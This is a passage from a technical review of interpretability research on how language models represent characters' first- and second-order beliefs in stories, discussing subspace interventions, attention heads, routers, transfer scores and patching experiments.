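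The index is weaker evidence than the experiments on belief and reality. In these swaps, the donor text contained the colour that the swap was meant to produce, so a subspace could succeed partly by moving the colour instead of selecting the context. In a control where the donor text had a different colour, that colour appeared in at most 13% of answers, but the control covered only paintings and only Qwen models. Pythia had the highest index, yet it did no better than chance in a separate test that asked for an object's colour in each of up to four contexts. If Pythia largely fails to keep contexts apart, a subspace that controls its answers can't reveal much about how a model does so.

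The companion study also found that controlling what a model reports differs from controlling what it reasons with. The prompt gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. A subspace trained on the colour question changed every reported colour but never changed the recipient. Another, trained on the recipient question, always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient about half the time.

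This matters for recursion, where the step for Carl has to use the result for Ann and Ben. If the value a model reports and the value it reasons with lie along different directions, researchers could control every answer about Ann and Ben without changing the copy that the next step uses.

### The reported "belief heads"

A third group, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), did report machinery for beliefs. In *Mechanist*, they built a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on the internals of other models. One case study used prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", when the final was actually in New Jersey. The model then had to complete a sentence about where James thinks the final is or where it really is. The system counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would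 score 50%.

In Pythia-1B, a model with 16 layers, a few attention heads had large and opposite effects when the system set their output to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Correct about what James thinks | Correct about reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One "attributed belief" head | 34% | 71% |
| Three "personal belief" heads | 100% | 21% |

The model's general text prediction barely changed, and removing random heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate heads for the two tasks, and they report similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5. Larger models have more heads for reality, however, with 25 in both Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B.

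Scores of 34% and 21% are well below chance, so the model switched to the competing answer. If it had lost track of the belief, it would have scored near chance. The models of Steele and colleagues switched in much the same way when they lost a router. The two studies agree that different components favour the believed answer and the true one.

The conflict with Sahin and colleagues concerns only the name "belief heads". Wang and colleagues excluded heads important for recalling plain facts, but they did not test photographs, paintings or any other outdated source. Their heads might respond in the same way to "The poster shows that the final is in Los Angeles". In the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the belief head is in the first layer, where a head's input contains only the words and their positions. Such a head may only detect a word like "thinks" or "reality".

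The prompts also differ from those about cups in that the text contains only the false answer, and the model has to recall the true one from training. Without the three reality heads, Pythia-1B almost always chose the place in the text, whichever question it had to answer. The heads might therefore help the model avoid copying from the prompt, which is also necessary in many tasks that don't involve beliefs.

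The findings therefore don't conflict. They would conflict if disabling these heads spoiled answers about James but not answers about posters and photographs. The findings would also have to come from the same model, and the largest model in which Wang and colleagues found any of these heads has 7 billion parameters, half as many as the one Sahin and colleagues studied.

### Looking for belief units the way neuroscientists do

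Two other groups borrowed a brain-imaging method called a localizer, which compares activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during matched control stories and selects the units that respond more to the false-belief stories. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied it to 11 language models, using ten false-belief stories and ten control stories about outdated photographs. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not reduce accuracy on three sets of false-belief questions significantly more than zeroing random units or the least responsive units. Zeroing units that a similar comparison had selected for hard arithmetic reduced accuracy on the false-belief questions more than zeroing the units selected for false beliefs.

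This could mean that the models have no units reserved for beliefs, or that the method is too crude to find them. The method did no better in mathematics, where removing the least responsive units hurt performance the most on one test. Jamaa and colleagues also acknowledge that twenty stories are very few for choosing among so many units.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, wrote a much larger set, with 100 new items for each type of story. They report that the units they found affect theory-of-mind answers. They also found suggestive evidence that the same units help with pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Pragmatic reasoning is broader than belief but still social, so their results are more compatible with specialized social mechanisms than those of Sahin and colleagues. Neither study separated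 first-order beliefs from nested ones.

### What cross-order transfer can show

These results limit what researchers can conclude if first- and second-order questions share a subspace. The value slot controls answers about reality, which involve no beliefs, so we would expect it to control answers about what Ann thinks Ben thinks as well. Transfer at the slot would show that the network outputs both kinds of answer through the same slot, but not that it keeps a shared record of who believes what.

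To support the stronger claim that the shared representation is specific to beliefs, researchers would have to find one that transfers between orders of belief without affecting answers about reality or photographs. Otherwise, they would have to accept that the orders share a general way of keeping versions of the facts apart. That would still be a shared representation in a useful sense, but the evidence would not justify calling it a belief representation.

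A general mechanism would also need more than the divergence signal found so far. In the cake story, a signal that means only "out of date" would rule out "shelf" but wouldn't distinguish between "drawer", "box" and "tin". Sahin and colleagues tested only first-order beliefs with two possible answers each, so a push toward the older answer would have been enough. As a next step, they propose stories with three or more candidate places and separate versions for different characters.

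Code could also provide a control for nesting. A program can copy a list, change the original, copy the copy, and then change the first copy, which gives three versions of the list, none of which is a belief. If the same components handled both this program and what Ann thinks Ben believes, they would not be specific to minds. This result would not show whether the components work through the versions one at a time or look up each version in a single record.

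## Do first- and second-order beliefs share a representation?

A network could represent what Ben thinks and what Ann thinks Ben thinks in the same part of its internal state or in different parts. Researchers can test this by finding an interchange subspace with questions of one order and checking whether it also works on questions of the other. Steele and colleagues did this in two Qwen2.5 models. In one model, the subspace that holds the answer worked for both orders. In the other, the subspace that selects whose view to report worked only for the order it came from.

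These are the most direct tests of cross-order transfer so far, but they are small. Steele and colleagues report them in an appendix as preliminary and hold them to a lower standard of evidence than their results on belief and reality, because each result comes from a single model.

### How to score transfer

The transfer score follows the same formula as the index for paintings and hypotheticals, but compares orders of belief. For a subspace found with first-order questions, *e(own)* is the share of first-order answers that a swap changes, *e(other)* is the share of second-order answers that it changes, and *e(random)* is the share that a random subspace changes:

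*transfer = (e(other) − e(random)) / (e(own) − e(random))*

If a swap changes every first-order answer and 90% of second-order answers, while a random subspace changes none, the score is 0.90.

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how strong the control is. A subspace that changes 50% of first-order answers and 45% of second-order answers would also score 0.90. The score is therefore most useful when the model already answers both kinds of question well. This limited Steele and colleagues to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with chat-style prompts. The model's answers were nearly perfect at both orders in that format, but its second-order answers were close to chance when it only had to complete a sentence.

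### One slot for both orders

In one example of the basic second-order story, Ben believes the cup is blue, but Ann knows that it is red. These two clauses again come in random order. The model has to output what Ann thinks Ben believes, and the correct answer is "blue".

A subspace found with first-order questions had a transfer score of 0.90 on second-order questions, and the reverse score was 1.00. The two subspaces shared three dimensions, compared with a random floor of zero. Steele and colleagues conclude that a nested belief reuses the value slot of a first-order belief.

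This result was not inevitable. If the question follows the story, the vector at the word "blue" is the same for both questions, but the model could still use different directions in it to answer each one. Something like this happened in the experiment described earlier, in which a swap changed the colour a model reported but not what it inferred from that colour. Transfer can also be low between contexts that seem closely related. In the companion study, Steele and colleagues found a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B that controlled stated hypothetical colours, but it kept only 33% of its effect when the model had to infer the hypothetical colour.

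The score of 0.90 is therefore evidence against completely separate storage of first- and second-order beliefs, at least in this model and this kind of story. It is much weaker evidence for a shared record of who believes what, because the same slot also controls answers about reality. The table compares transfer scores within Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Subspace found with | Tested on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
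| Belief or reality | The other of the two | 0.92 |
| First-order belief | Second-order belief | 0.90 |
| Second-order belief | First-order belief | 1.00 |
| Stated first-order belief | Inferred first-order belief | 0.47 |
| Inferred first-order belief | Stated first-order belief | 0.89 |

In this model, the slot transfers between belief and reality about as well as between first- and second-order belief, with three shared dimensions in both cases. Those dimensions may encode only colour, since the model chooses among four colours and three dimensions are enough to tell four points apart.

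The lowest transfer score in the table is for two kinds of first-order belief. Transfer seems to depend more on whether the text states a belief or leaves the model to infer it than on whether the question is nested. The comparisons use different texts, so this is only suggestive, but it would make sense if the model answered the nested question by finding a colour stated in the text.

### Did the model need to consider Ann?

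A more serious problem with the basic story is that Ann is right about what Ben believes, so a model that ignores her and reports Ben's belief will also answer "blue". The network might then process the second-order question as a first-order one, and we would expect a transfer score close to 1 whether or not it can represent nested beliefs. The story does rule out other shortcuts, since a model that ignores Ben or reports the real colour will answer "red".

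Other models do seem to ignore the outer character. You et al. found that when Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered second-order questions wrongly, they mostly gave the innermost character's own belief. The stories in that study were longer and harder, so this doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took the same shortcut, but we couldn't tell from the basic story if it did.

A better test would use a story in which Ann is wrong about what Ben believes. Suppose the cup is red, Ben believes it is blue, and Ann thinks he believes it is green. If the model tracks both views, changing the value stored at "blue" should change its answer about what Ben believes but not its answer about what Ann thinks he believes. Changing the value at "green" should do the opposite. If editing the same few directions worked at both words, first- and second-order beliefs would share a storage format while holding different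 contents. That would be much better evidence for a shared slot than a story in which one colour word answers both questions.

Using beliefs that the model has to infer would also help. In the companion study, Steele and colleagues found that inference leaves some trace in the slot of Qwen2.5-14B. A subspace found with inferred beliefs controlled the inferred colours of paintings almost completely, with a score of 0.996. In another kind of context, subspaces found with stated colours worked about equally well on stated colours (0.77) and inferred ones (0.75). If a network works out nested beliefs in the same way as first-order ones, an inferred first-order belief should transfer especially well to an inferred second-order belief. There would be no reason to expect this if the model only looked up stated colours.

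### A separate router for the nested question

For the router, Steele and colleagues did use a story with three colours, in which deception makes the nested belief differ from both the inner character's own belief and the truth. Such a story could say that Ben has misled Ann about what he believes, as in the green cup example. A model that ignores Ann would then answer "blue" instead of "green".

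Only the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, with worked examples in the prompt, handled this story well enough. The researchers used the same swap as for belief and reality, again with a donor text about a different object in a different colour.

Steele and colleagues report that the nested question has its own router. Neither the first-order router nor the nested one had any effect when used in place of the other, and the donor's colour never appeared in the answers. The largest cosine between the two subspaces was 0.34, so even their closest directions are about 70 degrees apart. The routers for belief and reality overlap slightly less, with largest cosines of 0.19 to 0.28.

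This is better evidence of nesting than the slot result, because the model had to distinguish Ben's belief from Ann's view of it. However, the text seems to state the nested belief outright, so a model could succeed by finding the sentence about what Ann thinks Ben believes, without working out the belief from what each of them saw. For the same reason, You and colleagues counted such reported mental states as collapsed levels in the audit of published tests. The router result therefore shows how a model might select a nested belief it already has, but not how it would arrive at "tin" in the cake story.

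The router might also depend on the wording of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a first-order router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", but Steele and colleagues ran this check only on that model and only with first-order questions. A nested question has an extra name and verb, and a component that detects them could look like a router for second-order beliefs.

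The biggest gap is that the slot and router results come from different models. One is a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, tested with chat prompts and two colours, and the other is a 14-billion-parameter base model, tested with worked examples and three colours. The hybrid account needs a shared slot and separate routers in one network, which no experiment has yet shown for beliefs about beliefs. The smaller model could use one router for both orders, or the larger one could store nested beliefs separately. On their summary page, Steele and colleagues describe the second-order result as the least replicated in the paper.

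### Past beliefs and paintings of photographs

The companion study provides some of the missing replication by testing other combinations of contexts, such as what Anna used to believe, what a painting of a photograph shows, or what Anna believes a painting shows. Steele and colleagues compared each combination with a simpler context it builds on, such as what Anna believes now. The table shows how much of a router's effect remained when they used it on the other context's question, and how well the value slot transferred.

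| Combination | Router transfer, each direction | Slot transfer | Model families tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.90 | Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.93 | Qwen2.5 and one other |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.89 | Two |
| Painting in a belief | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.97 | Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Mistral |

In all four cases, the combination reuses the slot but has a new router. The random floor for the slot was 0.03 or lower. The consistency across cases makes it less likely that the second-order result is specific to one model or one story about deception. However, the slot score for past beliefs comes only from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, while the router result also holds in a smaller Qwen model and OLMo-2. The prompt for paintings of photographs initially produced too many wrong answers, so the researchers revised it until the model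 reached their preset threshold of 80% accuracy on every question type.

None of the four combinations is a belief about a belief. In the study's behavioural tests, capable models were almost perfect at answering questions about what one person thinks another believes, but the internal tests in the table don't include these questions. Models failed on some combinations even in the behavioural tests. When told that "Anna might believe the cup is blue" and that she does believe it is a different colour, models reported the possible belief only 4% to 62% of the time and often gave her actual belief instead.

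The four combinations also cast doubt on the idea that routers are specific to an order of belief. Anna's past and current beliefs are both first-order, yet they have different routers. A photograph of a painting involves no beliefs, and it also has its own router. The network may form a new router whenever the text contains another version of the facts, such as Ann's view of Ben's belief.

To show that routers depend on order, researchers would need to compare questions of the same order. If first-order questions about Ann's and Ben's beliefs also used separate routers, the separation between first- and second-order questions would have little to do with nesting. If a single router worked for every second-order question, no matter whom the question named, that would be good evidence for order-specific routers.

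A similar check could use a painting of a photograph and a photograph of a painting, which contain the same two elements in opposite order, like "Ann thinks Ben thinks" and "Ben thinks Ann thinks". The study compares each with its simpler base but doesn't compare the two with each other. If one router worked for both, it would be responding to which elements are present, not how they are nested.

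### Why a separate router is not a recursive circuit

A recursive circuit would compute Ann's view of Ben's belief from the result of an earlier step, such as Ann's version of the story. The router experiments show only that a component at the question can select the nested value. That value may have come from an earlier step, from a record the network built while reading, or directly from a sentence in the text.

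The lack of transfer between the routers isn't evidence for or against recursion. Suppose a network works out what Ann thinks Ben believes by first computing Ben's belief and then adjusting it for what Ann knows. Copying in only the component for Ben's belief should give Ben's belief, because the adjustment is missing. The first-order router would fail on the nested question even though the network depends on it to answer that question. It would also fail if the two orders had completely separate circuits.

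A more informative test would be to remove the first-order router while the model answers the nested question. Removal should spoil both answers if the nested answer depends on that router, but leave the nested answer intact if the circuits are separate. Steele and colleagues used removal to show that models need their belief and reality routers, but they did not use it to test whether one order depends on the other.

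We also know little about what a new router contains. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that a router exists but not whether it is built from reusable parts. To find the router for past beliefs, for example, the search looks for directions that make the model choose what Anna used to believe over what she believes now. Both are Anna's beliefs, so the search can succeed using only directions that separate the past from the present, and can leave out any that represent "Anna's belief".

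The same problem affects the nested router. A search that contrasts Ann's view of Ben's belief with Ben's own belief will tend to pick out whatever the words "Ann thinks" add. The network might use the same component for Ben's belief in both cases, but the search would leave it out because it doesn't distinguish the two cases. The routers may therefore not overlap partly because of how the researchers found them.

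### Could the search create the result?

All these experiments use DAS to search for a subspace, and this kind of search can mislead badly when it has too much freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible function to divide a network's internal state into parts, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each input leaves a distinct state in every layer, that every layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network already solves the task.

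The proof works because a complicated enough function can do the task itself. It can recover the exact input from the network's state, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output a new state that leads to that answer. The swap then appears to confirm that the network uses the algorithm, even if the network normally works differently.

Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in small Pythia language models. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. Using a complex function, they could match the models to a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and had learned nothing.

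Steele and colleagues restrict DAS to linear subspaces, so the proof doesn't apply to their method in the same way. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested (410 million parameters), linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

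*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains another way a linear search can mislead. Suppose Ben's belief changes the network's state along a direction *u* that no later layer uses, while another direction, *v*, can affect the answer but normally stays constant. The search might choose the diagonal between them, *(u + v)/√2*. If two runs differ by an amount *d* along *u*, swapping their values along the diagonal adds *d/2* along *u* and *d/2* along *v*. The answer may then change because the state has moved along *v*, even though both original runs had the same value there. The same can happen in a subspace with more dimensions.

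In the companion study, Steele and colleagues respond to the objection by Sutter and colleagues. They point out that their subspaces are linear and that they compare each one with a random subspace of the same size. They also argue that a subspace that merely fits its training questions should not work in other contexts or separate the colour a model reports from the colour it reasons with.

Transfer only partly guards against an artefact in the second-order slot result. Both questions ask for a colour, so an artificial route to the colour output could affect both answers and produce a high transfer score. The router results are harder to explain this way, because the swap made the model choose a particular colour that was in its own story but not in the donor text.

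Removal is a stronger but imperfect check. In the example with *u* and *v*, deleting the diagonal would also disturb *v*, so a wrong answer after removal isn't conclusive on its own. The evidence is more convincing if the answer switches to the competing version of the facts, as it tended to in the first-order tests. The nested router in Qwen2.5-14B has not been tested by removal.

In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the learned function no longer worked well when the training and test sentences used different names. Testing on new sentences is therefore a weak test if they reuse the same few words. Researchers could find a subspace for the value slot using some colours and test it on others, and they could test the nested router with new names and new phrasings of the question.

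### Second-order probes in a grid world

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* also examines the internals of models for both first- and second-order beliefs, but does not test transfer between them. It uses GridToM, a set of short videos with written descriptions in which two coloured triangles move between rooms. In one story, the white triangle leaves the red room for the purple room while the yellow triangle is in the green room. The first-order question is where yellow believes white is, and the second-order question is where white believes yellow thinks white is.

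In the second-order false-belief stories, white is wrong about what yellow saw. For instance, white sees that yellow's door is closed, but just then yellow opens it and watches white leave. White therefore thinks yellow still believes white is in the red room. A model that reports yellow's actual belief instead of what white thinks yellow believes will answer wrongly, which makes these stories more demanding than the basic story about the cup.

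The researchers trained separate probes for first- and second-order beliefs on every attention head of two multimodal models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL-7B. In the first-order false-belief stories, the training examples contrasted the character's limited view with a view of the whole scene. At second order, they contrasted only correct and incorrect statements about what yellow believes. The two sets of probes therefore learned somewhat different distinctions, so a difference between them could come from the training examples rather than the order of the belief.

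The researchers then shifted the most informative heads along the directions the probes had found. The table shows second-order accuracy before and after this shift, with both video and text as input. In the last column, a pair of stories counts as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 48.7% → 61.1% | 39.8% → 42.2% | 0.2% → 10.2% |
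| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.3% → 75.1% | 37.8% → 46.6% | 15.4% → 24.2% |

Each question has two options, so random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time. Neither model exceeded 25%, even after the shift. The shift did affect their answers, but these models can't reliably answer the questions, so we can learn little from them about how a network represents a second-order belief.

The answer key may also be wrong. The listed answers appear to be reversed in both of the second-order true-belief examples the paper prints. In one, yellow watches through an open door as white moves to the purple room, and white can see that the door is open. White should conclude that yellow thinks white is in the purple room, but the listed answer is "red". If the other true-belief stories have the same error, higher accuracy on them would not mean better tracking of beliefs.

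The study reports no test of the first-order probes on second-order stories. This test would be easy to run with the same data, but if the probes failed, the result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers had first retrained both sets of probes on the same kind of contrast.

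## Does the model work through a nested question one character at a time?

A shared slot and a separate router would explain where a network holds the answer to a nested question and how it selects that answer, but not how it works the answer out. If the network goes through the names one at a time, the earlier steps should leave traces. You et al. looked for such traces in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, using HOPTOM, whose certified questions depend on a different event for each name. The models answered without written reasoning. The results suggest that they collect the names in parallel and take the answer from a single paragraph, but most of this evidence is also compatible with some form of step-by-step processing.

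### One paragraph matters most

In one experiment, the researchers blocked the question's attention to parts of the story and measured how much the log-probability of the model's answer fell. In the cake story, event 1 determines the answer for the full chain of Ann, Ben and Carl, so the first paragraph is the deciding paragraph. The intermediate paragraphs contain events 2 and 3, which determine the answers for the shorter prefixes. The table gives the average fall in nats.

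| Answers | Blocked text | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Deciding paragraph | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One intermediate paragraph | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | All intermediate paragraphs | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Correct | As many random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, matching a shorter prefix | Paragraph for that prefix | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, matching a shorter prefix | Deciding paragraph | 0.01 | 0.13 |

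A fall of 16.7 nats divides the probability by about 18 million, and a fall of 12.1 nats divides it by about 180,000, so the correct answer has almost no chance without the deciding paragraph. Blocking one intermediate paragraph has a much smaller effect, and would lower a probability of 60% to 36% in Gemma and 49% in Qwen3.

The number of important paragraphs also stays the same as the nesting increases. At every effective order, only about one paragraph per answer caused a loss of more than one nat when blocked. If a model looked up "drawer" and "box" before "tin", we might expect three important paragraphs at an effective order of three and five at an effective order of five.

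The intermediate paragraphs do have some effect, though. In Gemma, blocking all of them causes a drop of 1.2 nats, which is above the researchers' threshold and 20 times the drop from blocking random paragraphs. Averages can also hide a minority of answers that behave differently. A mean drop of 0.5 nats could come from a small drop on every answer, or from a drop of 15 nats on one answer in thirty.

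### Why a correct procedure might not need the other paragraphs

A correct recursive procedure has to track who saw what, but it doesn't have to name a place at each step. RecToM, the prompting method by Lei and colleagues, prompts for the object's location only in the last character's version of the story, so "drawer" and "box" never have to appear.

Such a procedure should give the same answer when an intermediate paragraph is missing. Suppose we delete the second paragraph of the cake story, in which the cake goes into the box and Carl looks through the window. In the shortened story, Carl leaves while the cake is in the tin, and nothing suggests that he learned of a later move, so the answer is still "tin". Deleting the third paragraph doesn't change the answer either. In each case, the deletion removes both a possible answer and the reason to reject it.

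This applies to HOPTOM's certified questions in general. Their deciding event always comes before the events that settle the shorter prefixes, and the full chain did not have access to those later events. HopTrace, the researchers' own program, would skip the records of the later events when it searches for the full chain, so deleting them would not change its answer. We would therefore expect the small effect of the intermediate paragraphs whether the model uses a rich record, a recursive circuit or several shortcuts.

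The result does count against the shortcut of going back one move from the cake's real location for each name. Deleting a move would make the count wrong. For the question about Ann and Ben, going back two moves from the shelf gives "box" in the full story but "tin" without the third paragraph. If the models had often used this shortcut, blocking intermediate paragraphs should have hurt performance much more.

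Blocking single sentences would be a better test than blocking whole paragraphs. In the cake story, researchers could leave the move to the box visible and block only the sentence saying that Ann and Ben each think the other has not noticed Carl. A model that uses this sentence should then become less confident in "tin" and more confident in "box".

### What the deciding paragraph provides

The large effect of blocking the deciding paragraph is also hard to interpret, because this paragraph usually contains the answer word. In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced, the last step fetches the answer from its place in the story. If nested questions end with the same step, blocking the paragraph that mentions the tin will prevent the model from answering "tin", no matter how it chose that answer.

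Results from the multiple-choice version of HOPTOM, where the model can also read the answer from the list of options, support this interpretation. Blocking the deciding paragraph caused a drop of 9.0 nats for Gemma and 4.0 for Qwen3, compared with 16.9 and 12.5 in the open-ended version. (These open-ended figures differ slightly from those in the table.) Blocking only the line with the correct option caused a drop of 1.6 to 1.7 nats.

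Part of this drop may occur because answer options also let a model rule out wrong answers without finding the right paragraph. At fifth order, blocking the deciding paragraph lowered Qwen3's score by only about one nat, which suggests that it relied on elimination for many of these answers. Still, the deciding paragraph was the most influential one in about three-quarters of correct multiple-choice answers, so the models do use its content. The open-ended figures probably exaggerate how much they need it to choose an answer.

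### Could the model combine perspectives while reading?

A network could also work out parts of the nested beliefs before it reaches the question. Blocking a paragraph would then come too late, because later paragraphs might already carry its content.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the network can't record in the first paragraph of the cake story that Carl missed the move to the drawer. It could store such facts only in later paragraphs, perhaps with a reference back to the tin. The question tokens could then use that reference to fetch the word "tin" from the first paragraph. This would produce the pattern in the table even if the network had worked through every name.

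Research on a simpler task gives some reason to doubt that models prepare answers this way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and had it complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If the model had tracked all the boxes while reading, its internal state at the end should show where every object is, not just which objects are in Box 1.

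In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token were almost 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box in question, compared with 50% by chance. Probes for the location of every mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes also could not recover a box's updated contents from the words of the instruction that changed them. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models bring the relevant information together only when the question arrives.

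These probes are linear, so they could miss information that the network stores nonlinearly or spreads over many tokens. The task also involves no beliefs. But the results fit what is known about how models handle first-order beliefs. Llama-3-70B marks each drink with the character and container it belongs to while reading the story, but retrieves information about who can see whom only after it reaches the question. Models may therefore store simple facts as they read and combine them later.

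HOPTOM also found that when Gemma and Qwen3 wrote out records of who saw what for HopTrace, about half of the records (54% in Gemma and 46% in Qwen3) each depended on only one paragraph. A model could therefore prepare much of a rich record without combining distant parts of the story, but this doesn't show that the models store the same records internally when they answer directly.

### Where the wrong answers come from

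At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been right for a shorter prefix of the question. You et al. suggest that the models tend to "stop short when tracing the chain back". A recursive circuit that starts with the outermost name would make these errors if it ran out of layers.

However, a random wrong answer would also match the answer to a shorter prefix fairly often. A fourth-order question has three shorter prefixes, and the multiple-choice version lists five wrong places or states from the story. If the three prefixes have different answers among those five, picking one of the five at random will match a prefix's answer 60% of the time. This baseline is rough because models can give other answers in the open-ended format, but Qwen3's 50% is below it and Gemma's 75% is not far above it.

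The same wrong answer can also have several explanations. A model that stops early could answer "box" whether it started with Ann or with Carl.

At second order, both models mostly gave the innermost character's own belief. This doesn't fit a procedure that starts with the outermost character and stops early, which would give the answer to a prefix of the chain. A procedure that starts with the innermost character and stops early could produce this error, as could a shortcut that ignores everyone else. Sorting the fourth-order errors by which names they leave out would show whether the models favour one end of the chain at higher orders too.

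Gemma made 214 errors, and Qwen3 made 187, in which the wrong answer matched the answer for a shorter prefix of the chain. Blocking attention to the paragraph that determines the prefix's answer had the largest effect in 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3. Blocking attention to the paragraph that determines the full chain's answer changed almost nothing.

They conclude that the models select evidence for the wrong perspective. This may be true, but the paragraph with the largest effect is usually the one that contains the wrong answer. Even a model that chose "box" at random would need to read the word somewhere, so blocking the paragraph about the box would make that answer less likely. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about where a wrong answer comes from than about why the model chose it.

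### How the names reach the answer

The patching experiment tests the order of the steps more directly. You et al. used pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name. For instance, one question might ask where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks the cake is, and the other where Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks it is. The answers are "tin" and "box", respectively. The researchers patched one token in one layer at a time and counted how often the answer changed.

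Patching the name that differed changed the answer in early layers, while patching the last token changed it in later layers. This shift happened at similar layers whether the outermost, middle or innermost name differed. Patching the other two names had little effect, so most of the information seems to reach the last token without passing through them.

These results count against one version of the recursive account, in which each name's token builds on the result from the previous name. The token for "Ben" would combine Ann's version of the story with what Ann thinks Ben saw, and the token for "Carl" would continue from there. Changing "Ann" to another name should then change the vectors at "Ben" and "Carl", and patching those vectors should often change the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) finds something similar in two-step factual questions, where information about the intermediate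 answer usually moves from an earlier token to the last one.

The one exception was that patching the later names had a weak effect when the outermost name differed. Such a chain would pass information in this direction, from the outermost name to the later ones, so a small part of the processing may work this way. But the effect could also come from the ordinary mixing of context, since every token can attend to the names before it.

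The experiment provides much less evidence about steps at the last token. Information about all three names could reach that token at about the same time, and later layers could then use the names one after another. In Llama-3-70B, for example, information about the character in a first-order question reaches the last token by layer 34, but the model doesn't retrieve the answer until layers 52 to 56. With a nested question, the model could use the layers in between for further steps, and patching the names would not reveal them.

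The experiment also doesn't rule out a procedure that starts with the innermost character. The word "Carl" comes last in the question, so the model can't use anything computed there when it processes "Ann" and "Ben". If it starts with Carl's belief and then adjusts it for Ben and Ann, it has to do so at "Carl" or later, and we would not expect partial results to move from name to name.

The similar timing may also have little to do with beliefs. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that, on questions with a fixed set of answers, four older models with up to 8 billion parameters identified the possible answers in roughly the first half of their layers and chose among them in the rest. If Gemma and Qwen3 follow a similar schedule, all the names in a question might reach the last token at about the same stage whatever the task. Patching questions of the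 same length that list three names without nesting them would be a useful control.

You et al. write that their interventions "do not rule out intermediate nested representations". They describe the layers as similar but don't say how far apart they are. A delay of one or two layers per name might be enough for a recursive step, and their description doesn't exclude a delay that small.

### Which answers the results describe

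The description of the patching experiment omits the number of question pairs and whether the model had to answer both questions in a pair correctly. Without that requirement, a switch from one wrong answer to another would also count as a change, and the results could show how names move through the network when the model fails to work out the nested belief. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that their models had answered correctly.

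The experiment suggests that the models don't always ignore part of the chain, because the answer changed with the outermost name in some pairs, the middle name in some and the innermost name in some. But a model could also use every name by collecting them in parallel and then consulting a flat table of who saw what.

Correct answers are also weak evidence of nested reasoning in these models. Of the 1,800 HOPTOM questions, Gemma answered about 600 correctly and Qwen3 about 455. The benchmark has 800 certified questions above first order. Among those that exclude the obvious shortcuts, each model answered only 10% correctly, so these questions account for at most about 80 of each model's correct answers. The average for correct answers could therefore mainly describe first-order questions and questions that a model can answer with a shortcut.

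The large effect of the deciding paragraph makes some shortcuts less likely. If a model answered for a shorter prefix and the place happened to match, it should depend on the intermediate paragraph, at least when the certified question has a different event for each prefix. But other shortcuts also depend on the deciding paragraph. For example, if Carl had never looked through the window, he would believe that the cake is in the tin. A model that ignored Ann and Ben would also take this answer from the first paragraph, as would a model that simply names the first place in the story.

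To find out how the models answer when they do track the nesting, researchers would need to repeat both experiments on the few correct answers that shortcuts can't explain. They would first need to screen out lucky guesses by testing the models on paired versions of each story.

### Looking for steps from layer to layer

The blocking experiment could also show when the model reads each paragraph if it blocked attention only in selected layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this method on GPT-2 and GPT-J while the models completed factual statements. Information from the words that describe the relation reached the last token before information about the subject did. You et al. don't report separate results for different layers, so their experiment shows which paragraphs matter but not in what order the model uses them.

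A recursive circuit that works out a place at each step should also make "drawer" available before "box", and "box" before "tin". Tang and colleagues tested for a similar sequence in their box stories by training probes to recover what a box contained before each change, then checking whether earlier contents appeared in earlier layers. In CodeLlama-13B, all the states became decodable in about the same layers. The models seem to combine the changes in parallel, although a person would naturally work through them in order.

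The researchers suspect this happens because the text names every object and the instructions refer to it directly, so the models can pick out the relevant words without updating a running state. Small models that other researchers trained on an artificial task did combine changes from layer to layer. Stories about nested beliefs also name every possible place, so models may use the same parallel strategy on them. But deciding whether Ann thinks Ben noticed Carl is harder than finding which objects someone put in a box, so the result may not apply to nested beliefs.

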